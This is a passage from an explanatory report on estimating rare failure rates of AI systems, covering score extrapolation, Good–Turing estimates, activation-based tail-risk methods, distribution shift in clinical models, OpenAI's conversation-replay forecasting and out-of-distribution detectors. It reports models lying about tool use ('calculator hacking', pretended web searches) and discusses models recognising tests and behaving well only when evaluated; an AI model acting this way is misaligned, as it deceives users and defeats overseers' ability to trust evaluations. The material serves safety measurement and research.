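G applies when the test lacks a rare group of queries with high scores, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose, in the example above, that 1 query in 10,000 is in a language that the developer neglected in safety training, and that these queries produce the harmful behaviour half the time. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test queries include none of them, but 100,000 queries in use would include about ten. If the test included none, the forecast for the worst query would be 1 in 49, when the true probability is 1 in 2. The developer could not detect this error from the ten highest scores in the test, because they would all belong to queries in other languages.

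The abstract of an earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes over-prediction as the typical error and the safer one. But when Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real prompts, the forecast was too low for every model. The prompts were marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt was scored by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one of the worse cases, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050. Either a missing group or an upward bend could cause such an error. Jones and colleagues may have had fewer low forecasts because a single model wrote all of their queries from similar instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than those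 of real users.

A better forecasting formula cannot help if ordinary queries reveal little about a rare group. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They extend the line from the small set, measure how far it falls from the highest scores in the large set, and train the model to reduce that error. This training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a score.

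The researchers tried this on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. About 1 prompt in 300 used a much stronger kind of attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. With new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. Ordinary training to prevent leaks reduced it less than sixfold, although it made the worst leak about as unlikely as the new training did. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and the method did no better than ordinary training unless the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

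The new inputs in these tests were always of the same kinds as the training inputs. The method can therefore handle a group that is missing from a small test but present in a large training set. The results give no evidence that it would help with a group missing from both.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

A test that has found several kinds of failure also provides information about the kinds it missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to use it. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once in n cases, the chance that the next case shows a kind nobody has seen yet is about:

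f₁/n

To see why, remove one case from the test. Its kind still appears among the other n − 1 cases unless it occurred only once, so f₁ of the n cases are of a kind not found in the rest. If kind i has probability p_i, the average value of f₁/n is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n − 1), which is exactly the chance that the last case shows a kind absent from the first n − 1. This holds however common or rare the kinds are, as long as the cases are independent.

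Suppose a coding assistant fails on 60 of 10,000 test tasks, and its developers sort the failures into nine kinds, four of which occurred only once. The chance that the next task shows a new kind of failure is then about 4 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the developers could fix all nine kinds without introducing new faults, they would estimate the remaining failure rate at the same 1 in 2,500, down from the 1 in 167 observed before the repairs.

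Testers could turn the estimate into an upper limit by keeping the list of nine kinds of failure fixed and running 10,000 fresh tasks on the unrepaired version. If four tasks showed kinds of failure that were not on the list, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the rate of such tasks would be about 1 in 1,100. This is another trial, one that counts tasks with new kinds of failure.

When a test finds no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is no more informative than the observed rate. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) avoids this by counting kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure. He studies fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. The fuzzer records the path each input takes through the code. A new kind of crash would also be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of new behaviour is at least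 as high as the chance of a new crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound for this reason.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-reading program and found no crashes in a week. He reports these figures for the first day. The last column, calculated from his counts, gives the rule-of-three bound for comparison.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance of a new path | Rule-of-three limit on crashes |
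|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 42 million |

The Good–Turing figure is a far weaker limit on crashes than the rule of three, and it has no stated confidence. It is more useful for deciding when to stop fuzzing. After a day, the fuzzer needed about 15 minutes to find one more path, up from a minute and a half after 12 hours.

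Both figures assume independent inputs, but this fuzzer concentrates on variations of inputs that have already reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued. A related formula for predicting how much of the code the fuzzer would reach was usually close, but one prediction was far too low. Ten minutes into a run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code, and the formula predicted 71.7% after five more minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new region of the code. The results also apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, which may have little in common with what users send.

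Learned systems pose a further difficulty because an analyst has to decide what counts as a kind. An X-ray classifier may run the same code on every image, so its execution paths can't be used to sort images into kinds. The ratio f₁/n is 1 if the analyst treats every image as its own kind and 0 if the analyst uses only the categories "normal" and "abnormal", and neither value gives any information about rare failures.

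### Estimating from inside a network

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues for methods that can estimate the rate of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes it. Its example is a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong. If each feature is strong in 1 case in 100, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are strong is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No test could measure a probability that small by sampling. But if the 20 features always became strong together, the true probability would be 1 in 100.

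Wu and Hilton (2024), also at the centre, built a method on the same kind of assumption in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They record a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, just before it chooses the next token. They split each set into two parts that both affect whether the model chooses a particular rare token. Then they combine the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so n runs yield n² combinations.

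Suppose the rare output requires both parts to be extreme, and in 1,000 runs, one has an extreme first part and a different one has an extreme second part. No run produced the output, but pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, one of which does, so the estimate is 1 in a million. This is right if the parts are independent, but if they tend to be extreme together, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher. The method chooses parts that are uncorrelated, meaning they have no linear relationship, but uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme together.

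Wu and Hilton tested it on three very small language models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model about 4 billion times on random strings of tokens to find outputs with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs. The artificial combinations did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which can be impossible. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result from SHA-256, a scrambling function with 2^256 possible results. But we can estimate the probability of that result as 1 in 2^256 by treating the function as random.

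Parulekar and Liu (2026) rescored these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula broke down when an estimate was exactly zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu's formula accepts zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also added their own method, which applies splitting to activations drawn from a fitted distribution.

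The ranking depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the artificial combinations on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the artificial combinations did better, because they tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Importance sampling often found no failing input for these outputs and returned zero. A method that tends to overestimate still doesn't provide an upper limit, since its estimate can be too low for the output that matters. The new method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where the real tail differed from that shape.

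Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes its averages, correlations and some finer features. On networks with four hidden layers, this method was in some cases over 100 times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate.

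The centre also gives a simple case in which describing a network one layer at a time fails. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, so the output is always "yes". A method that keeps no record of how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability of "yes".

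### Why every extrapolation needs an assumption

Suppose a test of 3,000 independent cases shows no failures, and a method is used to calculate, from the scores or activations, a 95% upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Suppose a second system is identical except that it always fails on one group of inputs, which makes up 1 in 2,000 uses. The test has a 22% chance of including no inputs from that group. When that happens, both systems produce the same data, so the method gives the same limit for both. That limit is five times too low for the second system, and this can happen far more often than the 5% of the time that a 95% limit allows.

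The same argument works for any limit below 3/n, because a group whose share lies between that limit and 3/n has more than a 5% chance of being absent from the tests. To claim a limit below 3/n, a tester must rule out the second system on other grounds. Jones and colleagues assume the highest scores continue along the line. Wu and Hilton assume that two parts of the activations are independent, and Parulekar and Liu assume the shape of the activations' distribution. The Good–Turing estimate needs no assumption about how rare the unseen kinds are, but it is an average and can fall below the true rate by chance.

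A method that reads the network's weights could in principle tell the two systems apart, because their weights would differ. But the Alignment Research Center notes that accurate estimates are NP-hard to compute in general, so probably no efficient method works for every network. It hopes instead for an estimate good enough to distinguish a network that sometimes decides to cause harm from one that never does. Even that estimate would apply only to the inputs the tester described, and a network could cause harm only on inputs the tester left out.

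## When use differs from the trial

The limits and estimates so far hold for the inputs that the tester sampled or described. After release, a system may receive a different mix of inputs, and sometimes the correct answer to a given input changes too. Statisticians call the first change covariate shift and the second concept shift.

Changing the mammography machine changes the images an AI system receives but not the correct answers, since whether a woman has cancer doesn't depend on the machine. The MASAI trial covered only one type of machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports how one AI system, deciding on its own, did with machines from three makers. With Siemens and GE machines it found about as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists (4.91 per 1,000 screenings, compared with 4.85), but it did considerably worse with Philips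 machines.

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, could fail through concept shift. If a hospital trusted the model and kept patients with asthma on an ordinary ward instead of sending them to intensive care, more of them would die. Their records at admission would look the same as before, but the correct prediction would have changed because the hospital used the model.

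Real cases often mix the two kinds of change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model that was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and then made simulated forecasts for the next six years. It still ranked patients by their likelihood of admission about as well as before. But its forecast of the number of beds needed, almost exact on the training data, was off by an average of about seven beds a day and was worst between 2020 and 2022. The pandemic probably changed both who came to hospital and which patients doctors admitted.

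### A limit for changed inputs

If only the inputs change, a limit from the trial can carry over to use. Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the trial and U(x) its probability in use. An input is covered if the trial could have included it. Suppose that covered inputs are at most W times as common in use as in the trial, and that a share q of use consists of inputs the trial never covered. As in the first section, I(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in use is then:

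Σ (covered x) U(x) · I(x) + Σ (uncovered x) U(x) · I(x)

In the first sum, U(x) is at most W · T(x), so the sum is at most W times the failure rate under trial conditions. In the second, I(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most q. If p is the trial's upper limit, this gives:

failure rate in use ≤ W · p + q

The invented X-ray trial found no serious misses in 3,000 outpatients, so p, the trial's limit, is 0.001. Suppose that people over 85 were 2% of those patients but are 10% of the hospitals' patients, and that no other trial group's share has grown by a larger factor. Then W is 5. Suppose also that portable images from intensive care, which the trial left out, make up 1% of use. The limit for use is then 5 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.015, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times the trial's limit. The portable images account for two thirds of the 1.5%.

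| Trial without failures | From covered inputs | From uncovered or separately tested inputs | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 outpatients | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 outpatients | 0.05% | 1% | 1.05% |
| 3 million outpatients | 0.0005% | 1% | 1.0005% |
| 3,000 outpatients and 300 portable images | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.51% |

A thousand times as many outpatients would lower the limit by only a third, because they provide no information about portable images. Adding 300 portable images lowers it further. If the classifier misses nothing on them, the upper limit for that group is 1%, and 1% of 1% of use is 0.01%. (Two limits now have to hold at once, so the company should set each at a slightly higher confidence.)

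The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every failure among the outpatients involved someone over 85 and that every portable image fails. A company that knew U(x)/T(x) for each case could weight the cases by it, as in importance sampling, and estimate the failure rate rather than bound it.

### Why W and q are seldom known

No X-ray taken in use exactly matches one from the trial, so if every distinct image counts as a separate input, the trial covered almost nothing and q is close to 1. The company has to group images, for example by patient age or type of machine, and assume that images in a group are alike in whatever makes the classifier fail. It can group them only by features that somebody recorded.

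Small groups make W uncertain even when the records are good. Suppose one of the 3,000 trial patients had a rare chest deformity, and five of 3,000 recent hospital patients have it. The observed ratio is 5, but the 95% upper limit on the true ratio is over 100. W has to hold for every covered group, including those too rare to appear in either sample. Before release, the company may have no records of use. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are one way to look for the uncovered share, and the next section describes them.

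The formula also fails if the correct answers change, because it uses the same I(x) for the trial and for use, and an output that was right in the trial can be wrong later. Even if the mix of inputs is identical, so that W is 1 and q is 0, the failure rate could rise from 0.1% to any value up to 100%. Adding the share of uses whose correct answer has changed would repair the formula, but the company cannot measure that share from the inputs alone. It would need new verified outcomes, which means running a new trial.

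### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. In 2018, Epic, an American company that makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Studies of such models usually report the AUC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

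Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, which Wong and colleagues called substantially worse than the developer's figure. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a similar AUC of 0.65 when it combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases.

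Different patients may explain only part of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. By this account, the developer and the hospital used different definitions of sepsis onset, so correcting for the mix of patients could not have reconciled their figures. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection.

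In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems after it had gone live. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so there was no general loss of performance. The first version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

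The sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to send an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while another could wait until 37. A hospital that copied its alert level from elsewhere could therefore get a very different detection rate. The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, and if those count as misses, the model caught 42% of the hospital's cases.

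Other recent studies found clearer losses. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* (2026) describes a model that uses mass spectrometry to screen bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Its AUC was 0.909 in cross-validation within the training period and 0.833 on later samples from the same instrument. On data from three other platforms, its AUC was 0.45 to 0.54, about what guessing would give.

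*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) reports that commercial systems' detection rate for bleeding in the skull was 7.7 percentage points lower in real use than in benchmark studies. The paper also gives this as a relative fall of 8.1%, which implies that the rate fell from about 95% to 87% and the share of bleeds missed rose from about 5% to 13%. A hospital using the formula above would have needed a W of about 2.5, or a q of nearly 8%, to allow for that in advance.

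### Silent trials

A hospital can find such a loss before it affects patients by running the system on live cases and withholding its output from the doctors. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls this a silent trial and notes that others call it a shadow trial or silent evaluation. Because the cases come from the hospital where the system will be used, W should be close to 1 and q close to 0 there, at least while the hospital's patients, equipment and habits stay the same.

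*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-out images from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded its predictions for new patients while doctors treated them as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model marked all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

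The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. A table comparing the two groups of patients would not have revealed the difference in file format.

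After retraining, the version that used only images had an AUC of 0.92 in a second silent trial and missed one of 75 obstructed kidneys. If the 75 observations were independent, the upper limit on the share of obstructed kidneys missed would be about 6%. But they came from only 28 patients, and one miss among 28 gives a limit of about 16%. A silent trial can remove the mismatch between trial and use, but it still needs enough cases to bound the rate of a rare failure.

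Withholding the output also keeps it from influencing the outcomes used to check the predictions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions and operated partly because of them, some wrong predictions would have looked right. But because doctors don't see the output, the trial can't show how they will respond to it. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent use can test diagnostic performance and reveal possible failure modes, but it can't directly establish whether the system saves pathologists work.

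Use can also come to differ from the trial over time. *From prediction to practice* reports a silent test of a model that predicted which patients would miss their MRI appointments. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 5,882 live appointments. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training period, 5% in the silent test, and almost 10% by the end of the period in which the hospital acted on the predictions, so even the silent test soon underrepresented them. Hospitals also have no standard way to run such a test, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026).

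### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation applies a similar idea to chatbots, but it uses past conversations, so it can finish before release. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, delete everything after each message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For kinds already known, another model labels the replies using fixed instructions, and the share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real replies to check the forecast.

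They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The researchers excluded business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. Any claim about ChatGPT as a whole would have to count the excluded traffic in q.

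OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or advice on violence. The researchers also compared the simulation with the assumption that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, for disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
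| Right direction, for all changes in disallowed content | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better forecast of a GPT-5.4 rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of a GPT-5.4 rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | Previous model's rate: 9 of 20 |

Three of the six directions that Challenging Prompts predicted incorrectly in the first row concern extremist content. In each case the test recorded 0.0% for both the old and new models, so it predicted no direction, although the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18.

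OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour for 60 forecasts across three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5. This is more informative than the correlation, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The actual rates ranged from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 replies, and with a range that wide, forecasts can reach a high correlation just by separating common misbehaviour from rare.

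For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. Its average score was slightly worse, and the test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.66. The assumption was hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Developers most need forecasts for categories with such large changes, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

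OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues explain that they improved the simulation after the model's release and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, which left the simulation ahead of Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8. They say this comparison should no longer count as confirmatory.

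The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. These inputs had the right mix, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation itself, such as tools that behaved differently. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. That figure comes from two similar models used in similar ways, so it can't serve as W for a model that people use differently.

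Coding agents are harder to replay because they run commands and edit files, and letting an untested model do that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model asked to tell imitated sessions from real ones mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

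Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the ChatGPT test with WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Models that recognise tests

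A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in the test. All the test inputs then belong to a group that hardly occurs in use, and q for ordinary requests is close to 1, so no number of clean test runs would lower the limit.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing it complete conversations and asking whether each was a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It did the same for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its behaviour. These appeared in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

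OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The results support the weaker claim that GPT-5.2 rarely identifies a simulated ChatGPT conversation as a test. A model might detect a subtler difference, such as earlier replies it would not have written, without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### The smallest rate the replay can detect

The paper and OpenAI's announcement give different figures for the rarest behaviour the researchers can detect. The paper's figure is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, and applies to the search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release. A behaviour with that rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the chance that any of them occurs fewer than ten times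 rises to 5%.

The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten times. There is little evidence for this. The researchers found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in these releases, and it was fairly common. If the audit needed 100 occurrences to detect a behaviour, the smallest detectable rate would be about 1 in 5,500. Even at 1 in 35,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 2,900 cases daily.

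OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit probably reflects the sample size, which was about 200,000 conversations for each release before GPT-5.4. A behaviour at that rate would appear once in such a sample on average. If none of 200,000 independent replies showed the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate in the simulation would be 1 in 67,000, provided the grader recognised every case.

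For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a method like importance sampling. They say it would not be enough if a new model can do things its predecessors could not, because the old conversations may never call on the new ability. If 1 conversation in 1,000 used a new tool that the old conversations lacked, q would be 0.001, about 67 times the upper limit from 200,000 clean replies. The replays also cover only one reply at a time, so they may miss trouble that builds up as the user and the new model respond to each other. OpenAI therefore continues to rely on adversarial tests, in which people or programs try to provoke severe failures.

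## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

In the limit W · p + q, the uncovered share q can be larger than W · p, and testing more outpatients does not reduce it. A developer can instead try to catch uncovered inputs before the system answers them. A detector is an extra program that scores how unfamiliar each input is and compares the score with a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold go to a person, and the system handles the rest as usual. With the invented X-ray classifier, all the portable images from intensive care would ideally score above the threshold and go to a radiologist.

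Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if the training data contained nothing of its kind.

### Four scores

Most detectors use numbers that the classifier has already calculated. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, written f(x), and then turns the features into one number z_c for each class c, such as "collapsed lung" or "normal". It converts these into probabilities:

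p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The simplest score is the highest class probability, max p_c. If no class gets a high probability, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

The energy score uses the same numbers but keeps their overall size, which the division above removes:

E(x) = −log Σ_c e^(z_c)

Higher energy indicates that an input is less like the training data. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs the numbers 2 and 0 for one image and 12 and 10 for another. The highest class probability is 88% for both images, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1, so only the energy score indicates that the first image is less familiar.

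Mahalanobis distance uses the features. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within classes. The score is the distance to the closest class:

d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 and another, unrelated one by about 10. An image that is off by 5 on the first feature scores 25, while an image that is off by 5 on the second scores 0.25.

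The nearest-neighbour score, which uses no averages, is the distance from f(x) to the features of the k-th closest training example, where the developer chooses k.

### Measuring a detector

Studies usually report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the sepsis models. Here it is the chance that a random foreign input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one.

A working detector also needs a threshold. As *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) explains, papers on this subject more often set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of foreign inputs that the detector also accepts. Another common measure sets the threshold to flag 95% of foreign inputs and reports the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs flagged. The first measure is more useful for an upper limit, because it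 is the share of foreign inputs that get through at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Results on images and text

The best-known benchmarks for these detectors are in OpenOOD, which separates far inputs, which are obviously different from the training data, from near ones, which resemble it in content or style. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pictures of plain textures are far and photographs of objects outside those classes are near. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.97 on the textures and 0.84 on one set of near photographs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed 18% of the textures and 61% of the near photographs.

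Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 23 methods on everyday, medical and industrial images. Their own method, PRISM, combines features from early and late stages of the network and needs no foreign examples. These are average AUROCs over near and far inputs:

| Score | ImageNet photographs | Medical images | Industrial images |
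|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

An AUROC below 0.5, like that of the energy score on ImageNet, means foreign inputs usually scored as more familiar than inputs like the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, even PRISM missed 36% of the foreign photographs and 21% of the foreign medical images.

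The medical results come from a benchmark that Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OpenMIBOOD*. It has three tasks: finding dividing cells in tumour samples, naming the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In their own tests, near images were much harder than the averages above suggest:

| Score | AUROC, near images | AUROC, far images | Near images missed at 5% false alarms |
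|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.53 | 0.64 | 92% |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.63 | 92% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.72 | 0.76 | 63% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.79 | 0.81 | 51% |

Far images were only slightly easier to detect on average because the surgical videos reversed the pattern. There, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 on near images, which came from other instrument videos, but only 0.51 on far images, which showed bowel polyps and eye operations. An unfamiliar image can also get a high class probability. When the instrument classifier predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys.

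*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles. Mahalanobis distance separated these articles almost perfectly from chat dialogues, with an AUROC of 0.998. For news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.69, and the detector missed 92% of the articles at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The standard method averages the features of all the words in a text, which can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose each familiar text has two words, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has two words, with features (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0). The paper's method replaces the plain average with learned weights, which cut the misses on CNN and Daily Mail articles to 13%. But on English-to-French translation, it still missed 70% of unfamiliar texts, compared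 with 77% for the best earlier method.

Inputs unlike the training data are harder to detect for a general chatbot, because its training data include almost every kind of text. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs as blurry for such models.

### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, and a detector flags 95% of foreign inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. For hospitals with 3 million patients a year, it would flag about 420 images a day, of which about eight would be foreign.

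| False-alarm rate | Foreign inputs flagged, per 100,000 | Familiar inputs flagged, per 100,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The lower rows assume that the detector still catches 95% of foreign inputs, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more foreign inputs through. None of the image detectors above caught 95% on average even at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

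False alarms don't by themselves make the system less safe, since a person handles the flagged cases. But they take up that person's time, and a radiologist who finds nothing unusual in 98 of every 100 flagged images may stop looking carefully at the other two.

### When detection can be learned at all

A detector has to recognise foreign inputs after seeing only familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, study when this is possible. They define the error of a detector h as:

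R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

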